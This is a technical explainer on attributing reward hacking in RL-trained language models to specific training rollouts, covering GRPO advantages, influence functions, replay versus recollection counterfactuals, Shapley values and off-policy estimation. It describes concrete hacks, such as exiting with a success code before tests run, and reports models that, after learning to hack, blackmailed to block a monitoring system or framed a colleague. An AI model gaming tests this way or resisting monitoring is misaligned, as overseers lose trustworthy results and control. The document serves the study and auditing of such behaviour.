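# Tracing Reward Hacking Back to the Training Episodes That Taught It

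## How reinforcement learning teaches a hack, and what tracing it means

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after the initial training on text, mainly to make the models better at mathematics, programming and using software tools. A rollout, or episode, is one complete attempt at a task together with its score, called the reward. The environment is the task plus the tools, files and grader that come with it.

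Reward hacking means earning high reward without doing the task the designers intended. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a gap between what developers want, which nobody can measure directly, and the proxy reward that training optimises instead. The standard example, retold in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), comes from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Researchers used the game's score as the reward, assuming that a high score meant a good race. Their agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, circled there indefinitely, and scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the course. A coding model does much the same when it writes a program that passes the tests without solving the problem.

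Tracing a hack means working out, after training, which episodes, scoring errors or environment bugs taught it.

### Why the origin matters

Where a model learned to cheat matters, even though a developer can patch the environment and train again, because the habit may change the model's behaviour elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in 2025 that models which learned to hack coding environments went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, independently reproduced the broad pattern. They trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, on 103 programming problems whose tests they had deliberately made wrong, so that a correct solution would fail and a pass generally meant cheating. Each run took 24 training steps. By the end, the runs that had learned to hack did so almost every time, and their scores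 on tests of misconduct had risen as the hacking set in. Runs that never learned to hack showed no comparable rise. One of these tests gave the model a chance to use blackmail to stop the deployment of a monitoring system, and another gave it a chance to frame a human colleague for a compliance violation.

The setting was artificial because the system prompt hinted at the available hacks, so the result doesn't give a base rate for ordinary training. In one variation, the training prompt described hacking as acceptable. The model still learned to hack, but its misconduct scores stayed close to those of models that had never learned to. This matters for tracing because two training logs could contain equally many hacks and belong to very different models. Jose and Stastny note that Golechha and colleagues saw no benefit from such prompts in the models they tested, so the effect may not be general.

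### The training loop

The training loop is similar across current systems. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one version, called GRPO. The current model writes several rollouts for each prompt in a batch, and a grader scores them all. The algorithm turns these rewards into advantages, which measure how far each rollout scored above or below a baseline. It then changes the model's parameters so that the tokens (word fragments) in rollouts with positive advantages become more probable and those in rollouts with negative advantages become less probable. The loop then repeats with the updated model.

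*DAPO* (2025), an open-source training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, generates 8,192 rollouts per round, 16 for each of 512 prompts. After a hundred rounds, an auditor would have more than 800,000 rollouts to search.

The update itself is a policy gradient, "policy" being the field's word for the model considered as a chooser of actions. For an action a in situation s, usually the next token given the text so far, the contribution to the update is

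A · ∇ log π(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of the action under the model, ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that raises this probability fastest, and A is the advantage. The update moves the parameters along that direction if A is positive and in the opposite direction if A is negative. If A is zero, the action contributes nothing to the update.

Sampling is expensive, so developers would like to take several gradient steps on each batch, but unrestrained steps can wreck the policy. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues dealt with this in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), which introduced PPO. Let ρ be the probability of an action under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. PPO maximises the average of

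min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and ε is commonly 0.2. Once an action with positive advantage has become 20 percent more probable, its own term in the objective stops pushing it further until the next batch. The *DAPO* paper works out what this does to rare actions: a token at probability 0.01 has a ceiling of 0.012 for that batch, while a token at 0.9 has effectively no ceiling. A rare hack may thus need reward many times over before it becomes a habit, and its history will then lie scattered across many rollouts. The clip matters only when there are several steps per batch, though. The *DeepSeekMath* run took a single step each time, and at the first step ρ is still exactly 1.

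PPO takes its baseline from an additional network that learns to predict reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, dispenses with that network and compares each rollout with others on the same prompt. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where "std" is the standard deviation. If the grader scores only the final outcome, every token in the rollout gets the same Aᵢ. The update then reinforces forty lines of ordinary code with the same weight as the one line that fooled the tests.

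### Four rollouts on one prompt

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a coding problem. The first three are honest and fail. The fourth quits before any test can run, and the test script records a pass. The rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The hack gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, or +1.73, and each failure gets −0.25 / 0.433, or −0.58. Some implementations use the sample standard deviation, which changes the advantages to +1.5 and −0.5 but keeps their signs. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things the estimate depends on.

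If the grader instead catches the hack and gives it 0, all four rewards are equal, all four advantages are zero, and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) states more generally that the policy gradient from a prompt vanishes whenever all its rollouts get the same reward. *DAPO* discards such prompts and samples more until the batch is full, so under that method correcting the grade would also bring a different prompt into training.

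An investigator who deletes only the hack's own gradient gets a different answer. The three failures keep their −0.58, because the hack's reward is still inside the mean, and the model still learns to avoid three honest attempts. They did fail, so perhaps that is no great loss. But the push against them exists only because a cheat set the standard. The difference matters more when one of the other attempts is an honest success:

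| Change made to the group | Hack 1; failures 0, 0, 0 | Hack 1; honest success 1; failures 0, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | hack +1.73; failures −0.58 each | hack +1; honest success +1; failures −1 each |
| Delete the hack's gradient only | failures −0.58 each | honest success +1; failures −1 each |
| Delete the hack and recompute | all zero | honest success +1.41; failures −0.71 each |
| Give the hack 0 and recompute | all zero | honest success +1.73; hack and failures −0.58 each |

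In the right-hand column, the hack gained weight and also cut the honest solution's weight from 1.73 to 1. Deleting the hack's gradient undoes only the first change, so the honest solution's weight stays at 1. Anyone who says a rollout "caused" something under GRPO has to specify which of these changes they mean.

Dividing by the standard deviation also favours prompts whose answers vary little in correctness, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. With pass-or-fail rewards, a lone success among G rollouts gets an advantage of √(G − 1). That is 3.87 in a group of 16 and 7.94 in a group of 64, the group size in *DeepSeekMath*, while a success on a prompt that the model passes half the time gets 1. One would also expect to find hacks among lone successes on very hard problems, since honest work seldom passes there. So a few early rollouts could account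 for much of how the model learns a hack. That would make it easier to trace the habit to individual episodes, and it would counteract the scattering effect of the clip. Experiments would have to show which effect is stronger in a real run.

### The rollout, the reward and the environment

This example uses a real hack from Jose and Stastny's environment, where a program could call an exit function with the success code before any test assertion ran. If a model has this habit after training, what should an investigator identify as the cause?

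The cause of the hack could be the rollout or rollouts in which the model exited early and was rewarded for it. These could be dropped from training, although the next round of sampling might well produce more. The cause could also be an error in the reward, which should never have counted a clean exit as a pass. Correcting that means changing the rule and regrading every rollout it affected, which under GRPO also changes the advantages of the other rollouts in their groups. Or the cause could be the environment, because the submitted program could stop its own tests. Moving the tests out of the program's reach changes what the model can do as well as the reward it gets.

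Existing taxonomies make similar distinctions. Wang and colleagues separate exploitation of the evaluator (a reward model, judge or verifier) from exploitation of the environment, which includes rewriting tests and tampering with logs. Dharna and colleagues separate gaming the training signal from breaking the constraints of the training environment. In practice the boundary is blurry. The CoastRunners score would probably have been a harmless reward on a track without that lagoon, and Dharna and colleagues conclude that one cannot analyse a reward function apart from its environment. They also describe agents in the strategy game StarCraft II that were rewarded for damaging enemy units. Some of those units regenerate their shields, so the agents repeatedly shot the shields down and let them recover instead of finishing the units off. This could be called a badly written reward or an awkward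 feature of the game. The researchers patched the exploit, and the agents later found a way to break the simulator.

A workable rule for tracing a habit is to ask which change would have prevented it. More than one change may qualify. An environment bug that looks like a single fault in the code can appear in the logs as thousands of separate rollouts, none of which is decisive on its own.

### Detection and attribution

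Recognising a hack is a separate task from explaining where the habit came from, and in at least some settings it is now the easier one. *HACKTRACE* (2026) describes a monitor for coding models that adds 8 milliseconds of overhead and has an AUC of 0.997, meaning it rates a random hack as more suspicious than a random honest rollout 99.7 percent of the time.

Such a monitor classifies rollouts by whether they contain a hack. Attributing hacking to a rollout means claiming that the final model would hack less if that rollout had been left out of training. The advantage formula alone shows that the monitor's flags can differ widely from the rollouts' effects on training. *HACKTRACE* trains its monitor to recognise attempted shortcuts whether or not they succeed. But an attempted hack that earns 0, in a group where another rollout earned 1, gets a negative advantage, so training discourages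 it. Late in a run, when all the rollouts on a prompt cheat and pass, a good detector flags every one, but none affects the model because their advantages are zero. A rollout that isn't a hack can also increase hacking. When an update makes honest failures less probable, other responses must become more probable, and some of those may be cheats.

A detector can still greatly narrow down which of the 800,000 episodes may have taught the hack, but it cannot show whether the model would have learned the hack without the episodes it flags.

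### Attribution on a fixed dataset

Researchers first worked out what such a counterfactual means for supervised learning, where the model learns from a dataset that somebody collected in advance. The plainest definition is leave-one-out retraining. Remove a training example z, train again from the start, and compare the loss (the measure of error) on some test example z′:

L(z′, θ₋) − L(z′, θ)

Here θ stands for the original parameters and θ₋ for those of the model trained without z. If the loss goes up, z was helping. This test takes a lot of compute because each example needs its own training run and chance differences between runs can hide the effect of one example. *LoRIF* (2026) needed 2,550 runs to check the removal of just 50 examples on the small language model GPT-2, with one full run and 50 reduced ones for each of 50 random seeds.

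Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a shortcut from robust statistics into deep learning. An influence function estimates the result of retraining from the finished model alone:

L(z′, θ₋) − L(z′, θ) ≈ (1/n) ∇L(z′, θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The number of training examples is n, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula measures whether z and z′ push the parameters in similar directions, and H⁻¹ corrects for how quickly the average training loss rises as the parameters move in each direction. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang found that the predictions closely matched the results of actual retraining. The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks usually satisfy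 neither condition, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) stress in *Under the Influence*. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that contained a given grammatical pattern or fact, then checked whether influence scores picked those sentences out. On average the top-ranked examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the pattern or fact. Influence scores can therefore give a researcher useful leads, but they are rather weak evidence that a particular example was responsible.

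TracIn, from Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, follows the training run as it happened. Each time an update uses z, the loss on z′ shifts by roughly the learning rate times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds these shifts up:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₜ ηₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ, z′) · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

The sum is over the steps t that used z, where ηₜ is the learning rate, ℓ is the loss and wₜ are the parameters. In practice, researchers compute it at a few saved checkpoints.

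A TracIn score measures how much a training example contributed to a behavior, while leave-one-out measures whether the behavior depended on that example. Garima and colleagues point out that if a dataset contains two copies of an example, deleting one probably changes nothing, even though the pair was influential. Training logs from a model that hacks habitually are full of near-duplicates, so leave-one-out may assign almost no influence to each rollout even though together they taught the hack.

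The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas most current models train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each parameter's step and carries momentum from earlier steps. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much this assumption reduces accuracy for a method closely related to TracIn. They fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model and compared the scores with the true effect of leaving an example out of its update. The rank correlation was between 0.16 and 0.33, depending on the learning rate. Accounting for AdamW raised it to between 0.28 and 0.67, with the highest correlation at the lowest learning rate.

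### When the model generates its own data

In reinforcement learning, removing one episode changes the episodes that follow, but these methods all assume that removing an example leaves the others unchanged. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, describe a circular dependency in which earlier episodes drive the policy updates and the updated policy produces the next episodes. Scores that ignore this loop miss part of each episode's effect, and Hu and colleagues warn that the error may compound exponentially over rounds. The gradient formula can't simply be extended to cover the loop, because episodes are sampled at random and gradients don't pass through the sampling step.

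The update on the rollout that exited early and earned +1.73 made early exits a little more likely, so the next round probably contained more of them. Those also passed and got positive advantages, which reinforced the habit until it was established. Without the original rollout, the later ones might never have appeared. Or another rollout might have exited early ten steps later and started the same process, in which case the original taught the model a great deal but wasn't necessary.

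When a model learns from a fixed dataset, the phrase "without this example" has one meaning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (Rege, 2026) shows that it has at least two when the learner gathers its own data. The later data can stay as logged (replay), or the model trained without the example can collect new data (recollection).

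## What theory says training logs can reveal

### A weight on one rollout

Suppose an auditor has the complete log of a training run and suspects one rollout from round t. Rege defines the counterfactual precisely by putting a weight w on that rollout's update. Training is unchanged at w = 1. If w = 0, the model still generates the rollout and the grader still scores it, but the rollout's update is not applied to the parameters. In the earlier GRPO example, setting w = 0 is closest to deleting the hack's own gradient while keeping its reward in the group's mean.

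Let h be the log up to and including round t. Let c be a continuation, meaning everything the model writes and every reward it gets from round t + 1 to the end. Training on h and then c, with weight w on the suspect rollout, produces final parameters θ(w, c). F measures whatever the auditor wants to explain, say the final model's hacking rate on a set of test prompts. Replay removes the rollout's update and keeps the logged continuation, c*:

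replay effect = F(θ(0, c*)) − F(θ(1, c*))

Recollection lets the altered model produce its own continuation. Sampling is random, so the effect is a difference between two averages:

recollection effect = Σ Q₀(c) · F(θ(0, c)) − Σ Q₁(c) · F(θ(1, c))

The sums run over all possible continuations c, and Q_w(c) is the probability of c given h when the rollout has weight w. Fixing the whole log instead of h would turn recollection back into replay, while fixing less than h would replace the particular rollout with an average over others the model might have written. Since only h is fixed, recollection compares averages over possible runs and can't fully explain why one unlucky run went worse than its average.

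For a small change in the weight, Rege proves that

recollection influence = expected replay influence + Σ Q′(c) · F(θ(1, c))

"Influence" here means the change in F per unit of weight, and Q′(c) is the rate at which continuation c becomes more probable as the weight grows. Expected replay is the replay influence averaged over the continuations the original run might have had. The added sum, or future-data term, accounts for changes in how likely each continuation is. If a rewarded early exit makes later early exits more common, only the future-data term captures that increase. In supervised learning the term is zero because the dataset doesn't depend on the model.

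The future-data term is also zero if F is the same for every continuation. The probabilities must sum to 1, so making some continuations more likely makes others less likely, and these changes cancel when F is equal. A rollout may therefore change the later data a great deal and still have a future-data term of zero, if the model was going to learn the hack anyway.

### Why better replay does not help

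Rege proves that an auditor cannot, in general, recover the future-data term through replay, however thorough. This holds even with what the paper calls a replay oracle, which supplies the probability of every continuation in the original run and the final result of training on each continuation at every weight.

The proof uses a two-round example. After round 1, the learner's internal state is w − 1, which is 0 in the actual run and −1 without the update. In round 2, the environment produces a 1 or a 0, and the probability of a 1 is σ(γ · state), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and γ is a fixed property of the environment. The final result is the value produced in round 2.

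Here a 1 counts as a hack. In the actual run the state is 0, so the chance of a hack is 50 percent for any γ. Replay with round 2 held fixed also gives no information about γ, since the result is the same at every weight. But if the auditor removes the first update and collects round 2 again, the chance of a hack falls to 1.8 percent when γ is 4, stays at 50 percent when γ is 0, and rises to 98.2 percent when γ is −4, even though the oracle's output is identical in all three environments.

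The theorem only rules out deriving recollection effects from replay results alone, however accurate those results are. The example hides how the data respond to a change in the learner, but with a language model much of that response can be inspected, because anyone who has the parameters can compute how likely the model is to write a given rollout.

### When a log is enough

Rege then asks what an auditor would have to assume for the log to settle the matter. The answer is that the model may influence later data only through its actions. Split each interaction into a prompt x, a rollout a and a reward r. The condition is that their joint probability factors as

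D(x | history) · π(a | x) · P(r | x, a, history)

where neither D nor P depends on the model's parameters. Both may depend on the history, including everything the model has written so far. Changing the parameters then changes only π, and when one divides the altered run's probability by the original's, everything about the environment cancels:

Q₀(c) / Q₁(c) = product over later rollouts of π₀(a | x) / π₁(a | x)

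Here π₀ is the altered model at the time of each rollout, π₁ is the original, and the ratio is an importance weight. If the altered model is half as likely to write one rollout in a continuation and equally likely to write the rest, that continuation counts half as much. Averaging F(θ(0, c)) over the original run's continuations with these weights gives exactly the average that re-collecting the rollouts would have produced.

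The result also requires overlap, meaning that any continuation the altered model could produce must have been possible for the original. Ordinary sampling from a language model gives every token some probability, so overlap holds at least formally, but sampling that cuts off the least likely tokens can violate this condition. The auditor must also know the update rule and the model's action probabilities, and be able to evaluate F. Rege states the theorem for small changes in weight, but the same argument covers complete removal wherever overlap holds.

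The theorem's formula lets an auditor avoid new sampling but not new training, because finding θ(0, c) means redoing the later updates. The formula also averages over all continuations of h, but a training log contains only one. The effect is "identified" in the statistical sense that unlimited logs would determine it, but an estimate from a few logs can have very high variance.

Rege doesn't check the condition against particular language-model pipelines, so applying it to them requires inferring from the definitions. Training on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed test suite meets the condition. Training with tools also meets it if the model's parameters affect the tools' responses only through the model's actions.

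Curricula that adapt to the model are harder to classify. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) describes a method called MoPPS, which estimates the model's success rate on each prompt from past rewards and favours prompts with estimates closest to 50 percent. The model affects this choice only through its logged performance, so the condition holds. *DARE* (2026) describes an alternative in which the current model rates each prompt's difficulty, so two models with identical logs could give different ratings and train on different prompts. An auditor can still handle this by treating each rating as another action, since it is text with a computable probability. This works if the log includes the ratings, or if the auditor knows how the ratings determined the choice of prompts and can work out how the altered model would have rated them.

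A similar problem arises with DAPO, which discards prompts whose rollouts all get the same reward. The discarded rollouts help determine which prompts the model trains on. If developers keep only the rollouts that reached the optimiser, their log omits part of how the model's outputs shaped its training data.

If developers retrain a reward model on the policy's outputs and the log contains those outputs, the retrained model is a response to logged history, and its effect cancels in the ratio. If they retrain it on fresh samples that nobody kept, later rewards depend on the policy in a way the log doesn't record. Rege proves that the log then cannot determine the recollection effect unless the auditor knows the rule by which the rewards respond. The practical advice is to keep everything the model wrote, including outputs never used in training.

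### A rollout whose effect changes sign

Replay can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Rege shows this with a two-armed bandit, a toy problem where a learner repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown chances of reward. Rege's example has no hacks, but one option could be a hack that always earns 1 and the other could be honest work that earns 1 with probability 0.9.

The learner starts with a 25 percent chance of hacking. In round 1 it hacks and earns 1, and the update raises the chance to exactly 50 percent. In both rounds, a reward of 1 shifts the log-odds towards the chosen option by the learning rate divided by the probability of that choice, and a reward of 0 changes nothing. With a learning rate of 1.5 in round 2, the possible outcomes are as follows.

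| What happens in round 2 | Final chance of hacking, as trained | Final chance without the round-1 update | Probability of this outcome, as trained | Probability without the round-1 update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack, reward 1 | 0.953 | 0.993 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Honest work, reward 1 | 0.047 | 0.043 | 0.45 | 0.675 |
| Honest work, reward 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.05 | 0.075 |

With training unchanged, the final chance of hacking averages 0.523. Replay calculates the final chances without the update from the rewarded hack in round 1 but keeps the original probabilities. This gives 0.528, which suggests that the rewarded hack very slightly discouraged hacking. Recollection also uses the new probabilities and gives 0.296, so the same rollout accounts for nearly half of the final hacking rate.

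Replay goes wrong because of the top row. A learner that hacks with probability 0.25 gets twice the push from a rewarded hack as it would at 0.5, which more than makes up for its lower starting point. But without the first update, the learner would have been only half as likely to hack in round 2. The bandit meets the action-only condition, so importance weights correct the mistake. The weight is 0.5 for the continuation with the hack and 1.5 for each of the others.

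The theorem concerns small changes in weight. In this example, the expected replay influence is −0.010 and the recollection influence is +0.226, where a positive number means that the rollout encouraged hacking. In the main text, Rege explains the opposite signs by describing a learner that gets no reward for a bad choice and corrects itself. This explanation doesn't fit the proof, in which the first reward is 1 and a reward of 0 has no effect on the learner.

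### Small steps

The obvious objection is that nobody trains a language model this way. One reward in round 2 takes the chance of hacking from 50 to 95 percent. Rege answers the objection with a bound for the same kind of bandit. Suppose each option's probability always stays between c and 1 − c, and no learning rate exceeds c/(1 − c). The gap between recollection influence and expected replay influence is then at most

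S · (T − t) / (16c³) · ηₜ · Σ ηᵤ

where T is the last round, ηₜ is the learning rate at the rollout's own round, the sum adds up the learning rates of all later rounds, and S limits how fast F changes with the policy. Halving every learning rate cuts the bound to a quarter, whereas the replay influence itself shrinks roughly in proportion to the learning rate. With small enough steps, replay is therefore a good approximation.

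How small the learning rate must be depends on the length of the run. With a learning rate of 0.001, c = 0.1 and one round left, the bound is 2.5 percent of the largest replay influence possible under these assumptions. With 100 rounds left, it is 250 times that influence, which is too loose to be useful. The bound is even looser for rare actions. A hack that starts in 0.1 percent of rollouts forces c down to 0.001, which makes the factor 1/c³ a million times larger than at c = 0.1.

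Some of that comes from the bandit algorithm dividing each reward by the probability of the choice. GRPO doesn't do this, although its division by the standard deviation also favours rare successes, more mildly. Even with a loose bound, the gap may well be small in practice, as *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found over two rounds of PPO. Still, the guarantee is weakest for a rare hack early in a long run, which is the case an auditor is most likely to care about.

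### Stopping after L rounds

An auditor can also compromise between replay and recollection. In Rege's version, the altered model gathers its own data for L rounds after the suspect rollout. From then on, the data follow the distribution that the original learner would have produced after the same history. The altered model trains on all of this data until the end of the run. L = 0 gives expected replay, and L = T − t gives full recollection.

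The error is the sum of the future-data effects from the omitted rounds, and it is at most

B · Σ Kₛ · Δₛ · (ρₜ₊₁ · … · ρₛ₋₁)

with the sum running over rounds s from t + L + 1 to T. B limits how far the suspect rollout's own update moved the parameters. Each ρ limits how much a later update stretches or shrinks that difference. Kₛ limits how strongly the data in round s respond to the parameters, and Δₛ limits how much the expected final outcome depends on what the model happens to sample in that round. An auditor who could put numbers on these quantities could choose the smallest L that brings the error below a set tolerance.

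Whether a short window of training is enough depends mainly on ρ, the factor by which each update multiplies the difference. With the other factors held constant, if each update shrinks the difference by 10 percent, the first 22 rounds of a long run account for 90 percent of the bound, so a short window is enough. If each update instead increases the difference by 5 percent, the first 50 of 100 rounds account for only 8 percent. A hack that is taking hold probably resembles the second case, since a small difference in when it starts becomes a large difference in how common it is some rounds later. Methods that look only at a recent window of training would then miss most of the effect.

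### What different methods measure

Rege sorts attribution methods by three choices: what the method removes or reweights, what it assumes about later data, and which outcome it measures. The table gives the main combinations.

| Method | What it removes or reweights | Later data | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution along one supervised run | One use of an example at one step | Fixed | Final model |
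| Local scores, as in *A Snapshot of Influence* | A record in the latest batch of rollouts | Short window only | Behaviour or reward at a nearby checkpoint |
| Replay over several rounds | One logged rollout | Fixed, as logged | Model after the later rounds |
| Off-policy influence scores | A prompt, rollout or training sample | Estimated from data already collected | Training objective |
| Sample influence in reinforcement fine-tuning | A dataset item or one presentation of it | Approximated by retracing the optimisation | Final training reward |
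| Rege's recollection effect | One logged rollout | Collected anew by the altered model | Final model |

These differences matter even when the calculation is exact. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, trained a simple classifier of clothing images for which they could compute the counterfactuals accurately. They ranked training examples by the effect of one extra gradient step, and again by the effect of slightly reweighting each example and fully re-optimising the model. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated. Rankings also changed when they replaced the model's loss on a test example with its raw score for the answer.

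Two attribution tools can therefore trace hacking to entirely different rollouts without either being wrong. An auditor who wants to explain a hacking rate but scores rollouts by their effect on the probability of one sample hack is answering a different question. Li and colleagues recommend settling these choices before comparing methods. Otherwise, disagreements between methods seem hard to interpret.

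### When many rollouts could have taught the same hack

Even an exact recollection effect can mislead if the model had many chances to learn the habit. Suppose a model hacks in 0.1 percent of its rollouts before training has reinforced the hack, and each step uses 1,000 rollouts. If the rollouts are independent, the chance that a step contains at least one hack is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. If the first hack is deleted, another will occur 1.6 steps later on average, so the deletion may only delay the habit by a step or two, and the final model may hack as much as before. With DAPO's 8,192 rollouts per round, nearly every round would contain several hacks.

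How much this matters depends on how rare the hack is. If it appears in one of every million rollouts, a run of 100 steps with 1,000 rollouts each has less than a 10 percent chance of producing it even once. A model that found such a hack by chance might never have found it again, so it would be reasonable to call that one rollout the cause. An auditor can estimate how rare the hack was by sampling from the model as it was before training, although confirming a one-in-a-million rate would take millions of samples.

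In the common case, the near-duplicate problem recurs, and each hack's leave-one-out effect is close to zero. Bai and Zhi (2026), in *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?*, give an exact version for supervised learning. In their model, the training data fall into groups of interchangeable points, and a model can learn everything a group teaches from any one of its points. Each point in a group of two or more therefore has a leave-one-out value of zero, but removing the whole group loses everything it teaches. *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* (2026) includes a small demonstration in which only three points of a dataset had non-zero leave-one-out values, and none did after the researchers copied every point once.

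In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern (2004) consider a candidate who wins an election 11–0. No single vote decided the result, but it would be odd to say that no vote contributed to it. They therefore define responsibility as a matter of degree, so that each supporter is less responsible for an 11–0 win than for a 6–5 win. Auditors of training logs may face a similar problem. If a model needs about 50 rewarded hacks to acquire a habit, removing any one of them would prevent the habit in a run with exactly 50 but not in a run with 60, even though each hack affected the model in much the same way in both runs.

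### Removing groups

The direct response is to remove many rollouts at once. The combined effect can be far larger than the individual effects suggest. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, worked this out for linear regression with m identical copies of a data point. Removing all of them has

m(1 − λ) / (1 − mλ)

times the effect of removing one, where λ is the point's leverage, a measure of how strongly the fitted line follows it. For ten copies with a leverage of 0.09, the ratio is 91. It has no upper limit as λ approaches 1/m. Adding up individual scores would give a ratio of ten.

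Choosing which group to remove is harder than removing it, because checking every possible group takes exponential time. The same paper proves that the usual shortcut, taking the examples with the highest individual scores, can fail even in linear regression. Recomputing the scores after each selection helps but takes more computation. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) reports a related failure in which small image classifiers trained on the examples with the best individual scores did worse than classifiers trained on random ones, because the selected examples were redundant.

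An auditor of reinforcement learning usually has a better starting point, because the hacks share a mechanism. All the rollouts that exited before the tests ran can be tested as a group with one retraining run, or several to average out random variation. Under recollection, however, removing a fixed list of logged rollouts is not enough, because the altered model will write new early exits that are not on the list, and training will reward them. The intervention has to be a rule that applies throughout the new run, such as dropping every rollout that exits early, regardless of what would have detected it in the original log.

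### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values, which come from cooperative game theory, divide the total effect among the contributors instead of testing one group. *Data Shapley* (2019) applied them to training data. Let v(S) be the outcome of training on a subset S. The Shapley value of item i is

φᵢ = average of v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)

where the average runs over every order in which one could add the items, and S contains whatever came before i. The values add up to the total effect of the data. If any one of 500 interchangeable hacks would have taught the habit, only the one that comes first in a given order makes a difference. Each comes first equally often, so each gets 1/500 of the total. Leave-one-out would have given them all zero.

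*Towards Data Valuation via Asymmetric Data Shapley* (2024) objects that equal shares give a copy the same value as its original, even though the copy adds no information. In a training log, the accidental hack that started the habit would get no more credit than the 500th repetition. The averaging also includes subsets that contain late hacks without the earlier ones that made them likely, and some of these subsets would not plausibly occur in any run. In *Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) restrict the average to orders that respect given dependencies, which seems the right kind of correction. They tested it on image classification and census data, where the learner does not generate its own examples.

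Calculating exact Shapley values for individual rollouts is infeasible. Liu (2020) notes in *Absolute Shapley Value* that an exact calculation may need on the order of 2ⁿ trained models for n items. At that rate, twenty rollouts would require about a million training runs.

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) avoids retraining by computing Shapley values for each gradient update and adding them up over the run. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that this method needs its validation data before training starts, but developers often discover a hack afterwards. Versions built for plain gradient descent are also inaccurate with the optimisers developers use. In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.11 between such scores and the true contributions under Adam. In-Run Data Shapley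 also leaves out the future-data term, because it scores updates along the run that took place.

Shapley values look more useful when the contributors are suspected bugs or whole environments. *Data Shapley* already allows a contributor to be a set of examples. If the model gathers its own data in each run, v(S) can be clearly defined as how often the model hacks after training from the start with only the bugs in S present. Covering every subset takes 32 runs for five suspected bugs and 1,024 for ten, before any repeats to average out chance.

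## Estimating an alternative run from logged rollouts

Rege's identification theorem lets an auditor use importance weights instead of new sampling, provided the model affects later data only through its actions. The theorem assumes unlimited logs. Before anyone trained language models this way, researchers in medicine and robotics had to ask how much they could learn from a log of realistic size, because trying an untested policy on a patient is dangerous. They call the task off-policy evaluation, which means estimating how well one policy would perform using data that another policy collected.

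### Reweighting a log

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, divide the methods into two families. One fits a model of the environment to the data and tries the new policy inside that model. Such estimates vary little between datasets, but errors in the fitted model bias them by an amount that is hard to work out from the data. The other family, importance sampling, keeps the logged outcomes and gives each one a weight. For n logged rollouts with outcomes g₁ to gₙ,

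estimate = (w₁g₁ + … + wₙgₙ) / n, where wᵢ = π_new(rollout i) / π_log(rollout i)

A rollout appears in the log with probability π_log. Multiplying that probability by the weight gives π_new, so the average of the estimate over many logs approaches the correct value.

Suppose half of 1,000 logged rollouts are hacks, and the new model is 0.2 times as likely as the logged one to write each hack and 1.8 times as likely to write each honest attempt. The estimated hacking rate is 500 × 0.2 / 1,000, or 10 percent. The cost of the reweighting is that the honest attempts now carry most of the estimate. The effective sample size measures this cost:

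effective sample size = (w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²)

It equals n when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single rollout has all the weight. In this example it is 610, so the 1,000 reweighted rollouts are about as informative as 610 rollouts from the new model.

### The weight of an altered training run

The environment's probabilities cancel under the action-only condition, so only the tokens the model wrote count toward a rollout's weight, not those its tools returned. The weight is the product, over the model's own tokens, of each token's probability under the altered model divided by its probability under the original.

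Rollouts in the same round multiply together, and so do successive rounds. Let θₛ be the original parameters at round s. Let θₛ⁰ be the parameters that result from training on the same logged data without the suspect update at round t. The weight of everything that came afterwards is

W = product over rounds s = t + 1 to T, rollouts i and tokens k of π(aₛᵢₖ | preceding text; θₛ⁰) / π(aₛᵢₖ | preceding text; θₛ)

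To compute W, the auditor returns to the checkpoint before the suspect update and applies that round's update without the suspect rollout. The auditor uses the resulting model to compute the probability of every logged token in the next round, then trains the model on that round and repeats these two steps for the following round.

Estimating from logged rollouts saves considerable time because it generates no new text. *Data-Efficient RLVR via Off-Policy Influence Guidance* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports that, for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, generating a batch of rollouts took 320 seconds on average, and a forward and backward pass took 36 seconds.

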